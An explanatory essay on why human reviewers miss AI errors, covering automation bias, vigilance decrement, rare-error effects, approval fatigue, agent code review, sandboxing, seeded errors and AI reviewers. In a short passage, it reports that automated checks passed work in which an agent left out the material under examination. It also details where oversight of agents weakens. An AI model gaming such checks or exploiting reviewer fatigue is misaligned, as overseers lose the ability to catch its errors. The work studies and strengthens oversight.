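An AI system's reliability can also change while people are using it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when reliability gets worse. In their study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal.

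The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They had written its recommendations themselves, so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half classified each sound on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a decision through before they accept a suggestion.

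Accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The researchers recorded answers from the group that answered first both before and after the advice, so that group's unaided answers served as a baseline. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly across the blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder sounds explains the decline. In the last three blocks, people did worse with the AI than the baseline group did alone.

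Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice didn't help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the group that answered first was right 52.08% of the time after seeing the advice, which is about chance for a question with two possible answers. The group that saw the advice straight away was right 64.58% of the time. Anyone who answered first and then switched to agree with the AI gave up a correct answer.

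The study gives less reason to believe that forming a view first does harm. The effect of the procedure differed across the blocks, but the groups did not differ overall. With 24 people in each group, the published averages and spreads for the last block are compatible with anything from a 27-point disadvantage to a 2-point advantage for answering first. Tested on its own, the gap in that block would have a p-value of about 0.09.

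Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it when asked afterwards for general comments, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Anyone who knew that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% by reversing its advice.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence dropped before they saw the advice, although their answers had not got worse. Their trust in the AI also fell, but later. After repeatedly disagreeing with a system that was supposedly 96% accurate, participants could reasonably wonder whether their own hearing was at fault.

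### Why forming a view first worked better elsewhere

The main evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In that study, 199 people recruited online saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

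When the AI was wrong, people in the three cognitive forcing conditions followed it in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion at once. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, cognitive forcing made no significant difference.

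In both experiments, wrong advice left people worse off than no advice. The results conflict on whether forcing reduces the damage, and several differences between the experiments could explain that.

The most important difference between the meal AI and the heart-sound AI is probably what people could do when they disagreed with it. The meal AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who had chosen the rice could see that rice was missing from the list and conclude that the AI had overlooked it. The heart-sound AI showed only the word "normal" or "abnormal". A physician who disagreed could replay the recording, but had no new information to settle the question.

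Participants could also be more certain of their answers in the meal task, because one ingredient on each plate had far more carbohydrates than the rest. Heart sounds are ambiguous, and nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound study reported no professional experience. The announced accuracy of 96% gave them another reason to defer.

Part of the disagreement may also come from what each study measured. Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing conditions in their main comparison, and only one of them asked people to answer first. They found no significant differences among the three, but their main result is weaker evidence about answering first than it might seem. They do cite earlier work in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding on their own. The heart-sound study had few participants, and the AI's failure in it was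 extreme.

*EduPanel* adds a little evidence for forming a view before seeing the AI's. Its participants scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, and they rarely changed their own scores afterwards. They revised only 21% of their scores where the AI's was a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score. No group saw the AI's scores first, so the order may not be the reason for this resistance to bad advice. Participants also changed only 17% of their scores where the AI was right, which suggests that people who commit themselves early may ignore good advice as well.

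In the meal experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the cognitive forcing designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing significantly improved performance on the full decision, which included finding the best replacement, only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%. If a team makes everyone answer first, some people will probably type anything to reach the next screen.

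It seems sensible for a gate in a research project to ask for an independent view only where the reviewer can resolve a disagreement. Before reading a model's summary of a paper, she could read the abstract and write down the main result in one sentence. If the summary differs, she opens the paper and finds the passage that reports the result. The heart-sound results suggest that without that last step, she may simply cross out her own sentence.

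### Whether a person and an AI do better together

People add verification gates on the assumption that a human reviewer improves the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

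People working with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the best of either alone (0.19), though this gain could be chance because there were only 34 comparisons.

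Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
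| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at recognising birds presumably also knew when to overrule the AI, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews did not, and they changed some of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

This is a problem for human gates, and it has probably grown. Models now outperform most people on many more tasks than they did in 2023, so there are more reviews of the kind where a person's judgement lowered accuracy. But in the experiments, people mostly had to give the final answer to the same question the AI had answered. A reviewer at a good gate has a narrower job, such as comparing a quotation with its source, which she can do without being a better historian than the model. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, while a gate may be worth keeping because it stops one disastrous error, even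 if it also causes a few unnecessary queries.

Later work suggests that the experiments may have understated how well people can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study ran for one session of about 30 decisions and never told people whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in studies with feedback (0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (−0.17), though neither result clearly differs from zero.

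Berger and colleagues also cite a critique by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. In that case, it is unfair to blame human bias for the result. This objection may partly apply to the heart-sound study, since its procedure didn't show participants whether they had been right. But real reviewers rarely find out either unless someone sets up a way to tell them.

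### What explanations and confidence displays do

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning doesn't seem to help them on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the meal experiment, people who saw an explanation with every suggestion found the right ingredient in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's stated confidence whenever it was unsure did not significantly change the results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

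Signal detection theory offers a way to understand this. A model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. If explanations make right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, the reviewer accepts more of both. The hit rate, or share of errors caught, then falls even though the reviewer is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can also have the opposite effect, at least on AI reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that longer accounts of the work made some of them reject more correct answers while they caught as many errors as before.

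An explanation improves detection only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. The missing rice was such a difference, but most people who immediately saw the list still followed the AI, presumably because they had no answer of their own to compare it with. Confidence displays help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If it is 95% confident in both its correct and its invented references, the reviewer cannot use its confidence to tell them apart.

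Feedback may make explanations more useful. In the studies with explanations that Berger and colleagues analysed, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when they got no feedback (−0.31). With feedback, they did better (0.30), though this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and the range of plausible values includes zero. People may need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can recognise a bad one. No study in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference could have other causes.

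Until someone runs that experiment, Jarmak's preference for evidence over explanation seems safer. Quoted evidence should come directly from the source file, because a model asked to supply a quotation may invent it.

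## Whether reviewers keep catching errors over long sessions

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors at nine in the morning may catch fewer by three in the afternoon. At least four effects can lower a reviewer's hit rate over a long project, and they call for different remedies, though people usually attribute the decline to tiredness.

| Effect | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent on a monitoring task |
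| Prevalence effect | Errors that turn up only rarely |
| Complacency | A run of correct output |
| Approval fatigue | Many requests for approval |

In practice, these effects occur together. A reviewer checking her 300th reference of the afternoon has worked for hours, found almost no errors, seen the model get the last fifty right, and pressed "approve" nearly 300 times. If she then misses an invented reference, nobody can tell which effect was responsible. Experiments can separate the effects by changing one factor at a time.

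### Time on task

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators missed German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe the test he built. A pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and observers had to notice its occasional double jumps. They caught about 84% of them in the first half hour and 74% in the second. Over the remaining hour their hit rate fell only slightly further, to about 72%.

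The decline can start much sooner. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which people watch a stream of images and report any that stay on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8, and detection drops within three minutes.

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether observers lose sensitivity or just become more reluctant to respond. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to two experiments from 1963, one of which found that observers adopted a stricter criterion and the other that they lost sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis seemed to settle the matter, because sensitivity fell in the great majority of its 138 experimental conditions. Critics later pointed out that observers in many modern vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms. When false alarms are that rare, a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity, for the reason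 given in the previous section.

The newest analyses mostly favour the critics. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, one study found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later studies using the same method replicated only the criterion shift and the lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in all cases. Such a loss seems most likely when items arrive every couple of seconds and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

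Lapses matter more for a reviewer than the technical dispute suggests. Suppose the reviewer from the gate example, who catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones, stops paying attention for half the afternoon and lets everything through during that time. Her overall hit rate is 40% and her false alarm rate is 2.5%. Her d′ appears to fall from 2.49 to 1.71, and her c rises from 0.40 to 1.11. Someone reading these numbers might conclude that her judgement has changed, although it is as good as ever whenever she is paying attention. A break might help her, whereas telling her to be more suspicious would do little good.

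### When errors are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they report something. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, false alarms fell along with hits, which suggests that people became less willing to report a tool rather than less able to detect one.

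The effect also occurs in ordinary clinical work. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms that showed cancer into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer.

Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, presumably because they had been pressing "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group then showed that this option didn't solve the problem for harder pictures, such as those of crowded bags. Letting reviewers reopen approved items gives some protection, but only if they notice the slip.

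A stricter criterion is also partly the right response to rare errors. In the gate example, where 5% of claims were wrong, the best criterion (c = −0.16) gave a hit rate of 92%. If only 1% are wrong, the best c rises to about 0.51 and the hit rate drops to 77%, because almost every extra flag would be a false alarm.

This ideal reviewer misses a larger share of errors as models improve. In 1,000 claims of which 5% are wrong, she lets about 4 errors through. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, she lets about 2.3 through, so an 80% drop in errors reduces the number that escape by less than half. Real reviewers may do worse, since nobody tells them the new error rate and they have to guess it from how often they find an error.

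### After a run of correct output

Complacency depends on where people direct their attention. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The automation sometimes failed to respond to a fault, and the volunteers had to step in. They caught 33% of these failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the failures. Having other work to do therefore contributes to complacency, and it is usually why people delegate to an AI agent.

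Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. A reliable system needs only occasional checks, so even someone who checks it on an ideal schedule will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experiment has to establish that people checked less often than they should have. The objection is fair, and it also means that d′ and c are poor measures of complacency, since both assume that the reviewer has looked at the item.

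Spatola (2026), who studies how people rely on AI, reports a similar pattern in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an article for Tech Policy Press. According to the article, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is a summary for policymakers and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

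In a more detailed experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers varied the order.

When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct solution came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. One success seems to have restored their trust. However, those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. The finding needs to be tested in a larger study before anyone bases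 a schedule on it.

### Too many requests

Approval fatigue can begin early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for when users answer so many of an agent's prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They blame the design as much as the user, who has to pursue her own goal, grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee side effects all at once, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it.

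The problem predates AI agents, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points to research on it in phone apps, cookie notices and browser warnings. In the best-known of these studies, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17% of Android users paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. This doesn't show that repetition caused the inattention. Better evidence on repetition comes from medicine, where Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a software reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

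Agents make the problem worse in one respect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a reviewer who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, or "YOLO mode", and some said they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

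Interview evidence is much the same. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study therefore warns that a long record of approvals may reflect habit or a deadline just as easily as growing trust. If developers use approvals as training data, this could lead to the loop that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, in which careless approvals teach the next model that careless work is acceptable.

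However, people don't always start ignoring warnings they see repeatedly. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The warnings' design and relevance probably account for much of the difference.

### Months of reviewing AI-written code

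The longest records of people reviewing AI output come from software. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request, which someone else can approve, comment on or send back for revision. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in total.

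Reviewers approved 30.5% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least twenty reviews, the approval rate rose unevenly from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last. Of all the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

The reviewers' comments did not become shorter or vaguer, though they should have if the reviewers were getting careless. Yu and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary, density of information, references to specific code and requests for concrete action. None of these declined steadily, and the average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the start and the end. A more flexible comparison found that each reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones by more than chance. That could equally reflect habituation or a change in the code under review.

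Yu and colleagues treat the rising approval rate as a sign of habituation, but the data can't establish this because the study didn't count the defects that reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the pull requests that need changes and wrongly hold up 5% of the rest. Approval would rise from 30.5% to 36.6% if the share needing changes fell from 86% to 78%, or if that share stayed at 86% and reviewers caught 73% of those pull requests instead of 80%. Coding agents improved quickly in 2025, so better code is at least as plausible an explanation as worse reviewing.

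Reviewers' workloads have clearly grown in some places. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through a "2x mandate", a push to double output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If both changes cover the same period, each reviewer was handling about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before, and the rest of the increase went through without human review.

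The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their previous level while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs, so there were about 22% fewer reversals per pull request. Reviewers also left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, which suggests they weren't approving them without scrutiny. Reversals count only the mistakes that somebody has noticed, so problems that take longer to appear could still be accumulating.

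The evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research repositories, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that had barely changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors to allow for differences in their output. The review rate fell most, from about 50% to below 30%, among those the paper calls fleet operators, who presumably run many agents at once.

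Tools meant to help reviewers can add to their workload. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers had 10% more pull requests to review and about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

### Reviewers who did not get worse

The largest test of the effect of long sessions in real work found no harm. Two people read every screening mammogram in England, usually in the same order. If detection dropped towards the end of a batch, both readers would be more likely to miss cancers in the same women. In a trial published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second reader work through half of the batches in reverse order, so that any drop would affect different women for each reader. Across almost 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% of those in the reversed batches and 0.87% of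 the others.

A 2024 analysis of the same readers found no vigilance decrement, so that result need not mean that changing the order is a poor remedy. As a session went on, false alarms fell and the hit rate did not change significantly. The readers were trained specialists who worked at their own pace through batches of about 35 women, and fewer than one case in a hundred was cancer. Under these conditions, rare targets and time on task together did not produce the decline seen in laboratory studies.

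Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 military personnel awake for about 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the sea floor for threats, with software marking possible targets. The hit rate was 79% when participants were fresh, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. False alarms fell, and the average time to finish dropped from 103 minutes in the first session to 73 in the last.

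The study compares whole sessions, so it can't rule out a decline within each one. Each session also contained only five of the main targets, and practice may have hidden some of the harm from lost sleep. By the last session, participants' confidence did become a poorer guide to whether they were right, mainly because they had grown more confident in their false alarms.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. There was no group without this feedback, so practice could explain part of the gain, but a vigilance decrement would have lowered the rate. In the heart-sound study, unaided accuracy also did not decline across the forty recordings.

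### How far this applies to reading a draft

A wrong date in a manuscript stays on the page, unlike the signal Mackworth's observers watched for, which vanished in about a second. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. A reviewer also sets her own pace, can reread a paragraph and usually has more interesting material to look at than a pointer. These conditions should make reading a draft more resistant to the vigilance decrement than watching a dial.

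But a lasting signal becomes a fleeting one if the reader scrolls past it. Someone who skims a chapter and never goes back has only one chance to catch each error, much like a radar operator. Reading a continuous log of an agent's actions is even closer to the laboratory task, especially if the agent keeps working during the reading.

Reviewing is also harder than monitoring in a way that vigilance experiments don't capture. Mackworth's observers knew what a double jump looked like, but a reviewer often has to work out what could be wrong and how to test for it. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues analysed, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In only 35 did they produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. More alertness alone would not have helped the participants who were already checking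 but didn't find the right test. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have produced the wrong balance.

The claim that reviewers of AI-written prose catch fewer errors with each hour is extrapolated from other tasks, and the evidence from mammography counts against a simple version of it. None of these studies planted errors in such prose and measured how many a reviewer caught in the first, third and fifth hour. The direct measurements with AI are narrower and show rising approval rates over months of code review, a growing workload, and many missed defects in a laboratory session that probably lasted about an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Fan and colleagues to support the view that repeatedly verifying AI-written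 code can contribute to fatigue.

### Breaks, rotation and fewer requests

The oldest evidence is for breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even an interruption by telephone, reduced or removed the decline. Telling people how they were doing also worked, but urging them to be especially attentive did not. In another early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A break takes so little of a reviewer's time that it is worth taking even if reviewing drafts is less tiring than watching dials.

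The right session length is much less certain. European aviation rules normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image reading, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. A person checking an argument might need 20 minutes just to understand it, so copying the rule would probably do more harm than good. A safer approach is to start by checking the claims the conclusion depends on and leave the formatting for later in the day.

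Rotating reviewers brings in someone who is fresh and has not watched the model succeed all week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and training people to recognise their own fatigue, but their position paper tests neither measure. A new reviewer has to learn the project and may miss a contradiction that the previous one would have spotted. Rotation therefore suits self-contained checks, such as comparing quotations with their sources, better than a review of the whole argument.

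Reviewers can't rely on noticing when they need relief. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect. Time spent was a better clue. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with their usual ratings, so a reviewer who thinks she checked one chapter less carefully than the last is probably right.

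The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. A sandbox, an area that an agent can't do lasting damage outside of, removes the need to approve each harmless step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval prompts in its coding tool Claude Code by 84%. If 2 of every 100 prompts are dangerous and the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, the dangerous share of the remaining prompts rises from 2% to 12.5%. Sandboxing should therefore counter the prevalence effect as well as fatigue.

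The 84% figure refers to prompts and doesn't measure how many mistakes were prevented, and a badly configured sandbox lets actions through without anyone seeing them. Approving a whole plan in advance also reduces the number of requests, but it only works if the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers tend to assume it will. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that the user has little or no control over.

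### Seeded errors

Airports can measure screeners' attention during their work with software called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the program then shows whether it was artificial. Supervisors learn what share of the inserted threats she catches, and she gets feedback and sees threats more often than she otherwise would.

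In 2007 Wolfe's group found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The experiment used luggage pictures in a laboratory, and the method's effect on manuscripts is unknown. It is simple to copy, though, since a colleague could alter a few dates, quotations or references in a duplicate of the draft and keep a list of the changes.

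Seeding errors to make a reviewer more suspicious can backfire. Suppose that 4 of 400 references are wrong and a colleague adds 16 seeded errors, raising the error rate from 1% to almost 5%. If the reviewer flags as readily as a 5% error rate warrants, her hit rate rises from 77% to 92%, and she catches about 0.6 more of the four real errors on average. She also raises about 39 more false alarms. Using the times in the gate example, she saves 168 minutes of later repairs but wastes 390 on false alarms. The trade makes sense for bombs and other errors with very high stakes, and for a reviewer who was too reluctant to flag in the first place, which may be the more common case.

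Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measurement, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hit rate from 80% in the first hour to 60% in the third, a team would need about 80 seeded errors in each of those hours. No single draft can hold that many, so the team would have to combine results from many sessions. A writer working alone will get only a rough idea.

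The result also depends on which errors the colleague plants. In the programming experiment, participants fixed one silent defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot. Planting errors that are easy to catch can make a poor gate look excellent. It is better to copy mistakes the model has made and to mix them evenly across the beginning, middle and end of a session.

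Seeded errors must not reach the finished work or the model's next step. The colleague should plant them in a separate copy, keep the list where the reviewer and the model can't see it, and discard the copy afterwards. Someone has to transfer any real corrections from the copy to the master by hand, and a text search can then confirm that the master contains none of the planted errors.

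## What automated checks and AI reviewers add

Teams can save a human reviewer some work by running other checks first, usually automated checks and then an AI reviewer. Automated checks take seconds and give the same answer every time, so nobody needs to read work that fails them. An AI reviewer can handle questions that no fixed rule covers, but someone has to sort through the problems it flags. The human reviewer comes last because their time is the most limited and they make the decision.

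Suppose a draft cites a paper for the claim that a drug halved relapses among 412 patients. A script can check whether a paper with that title and those authors exists, and whether the number in the draft's table is also 412. An AI reviewer with access to the paper can find the passage on relapses and point out that the drug halved them only in patients under 40. A person then decides whether a result for younger patients is enough to support the draft's argument.

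### Mechanical checks

Some mechanical checks need only arithmetic. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers applied this test to psychology papers in 2016, and about half of the 71 papers they could check contained at least one impossible average. A non-fiction writer could automate the quotation check recommended earlier with a script that searches the interview transcripts for each quotation's exact words.

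A mechanical check can also pass work for the wrong reason. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the checks in their own catalogue of automated agent tasks and found 47 that had passed review even though an agent could satisfy them by leaving out the thing under examination. For example, an empty account book passes a check that the accounts balance. Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that wasn't on the list.

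After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the checks blocked every one. They then tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, and 14 of 60 damaged pieces got through. One was a contract with all its clause headings and no text beneath them. These rates apply only to their checks, but the method is easy to copy. Before relying on a check, a team can delete the material it is supposed to examine, or damage that material in a way the check's author didn't have in mind, and see whether the work still passes.

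### A second look in a fresh session

The simplest form of AI review is to ask the model that did the work to check it. The conversation still contains the model's reasons for every choice, which may make it more likely to approve the result. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a remedy by pasting only the finished work into a new session and asking for a review there.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, one of each type. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with up to three runs of each.

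| What the AI reviewer had | Planted errors found | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished piece | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The finished piece and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The full conversation and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Song compared the conditions on a score that combines the two columns. The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the old session (p = 0.26) or a fresh review that included the original request (p = 0.057). The significant difference may partly reflect language, because the model reviewed in English in fresh sessions and in Korean in old ones.

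In a fresh session, the model found 48% of factual errors, compared with 50% for a single review in the old session. It found 37% of contradictions (35% in the old session), 19% of omissions (20%) and 19% of passages that readers could misunderstand (18%). It found only 13% of contextual errors (18%), such as code that wouldn't work in the environment it was written for. Song did not test whether any of the differences by error type, severity or kind of document were statistically significant. The gap between factual and contextual errors is probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences of a few points between the two methods could easily be.

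The study's history is a good argument for keeping raw records. Its first version claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later discovered that in one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were real model output. Without that run, two of the three advantages were no longer significant.

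An AI review of the paper itself, also in a fresh session, found 15 errors but missed wrong or invented author names in seven of the paper's 15 references. A later session caught them. A database search would probably have found most of them at the start, which is a good reason to run mechanical checks first.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Newer models do much better on some tests. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI systems between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. The eleven systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A model can find mismatched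 numbers by comparing them, but finding an omission requires knowledge of what the paper should include.

GPT-5.5's reviews cost about 30 cents per paper, but they contained 512 comments in total, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were right. Someone has to read them all, and that person's time could cost much more than the reviews.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table shows what four of the twelve systems tested found in the astrophysics papers. All four had essentially the same long instructions. Claude Code used the same model as the system in the first row, but could also run code and download papers. SKEPTHICAL, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies and always retrieves the cited papers.

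| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

There were only about 45 errors of each type, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, the results suggest that an AI reviewer benefits from resources it lacks, such as a calculator or the text of the cited paper. On the machine-learning papers, retrieval gave SKEPTHICAL no advantage in checking citations, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature well in training.

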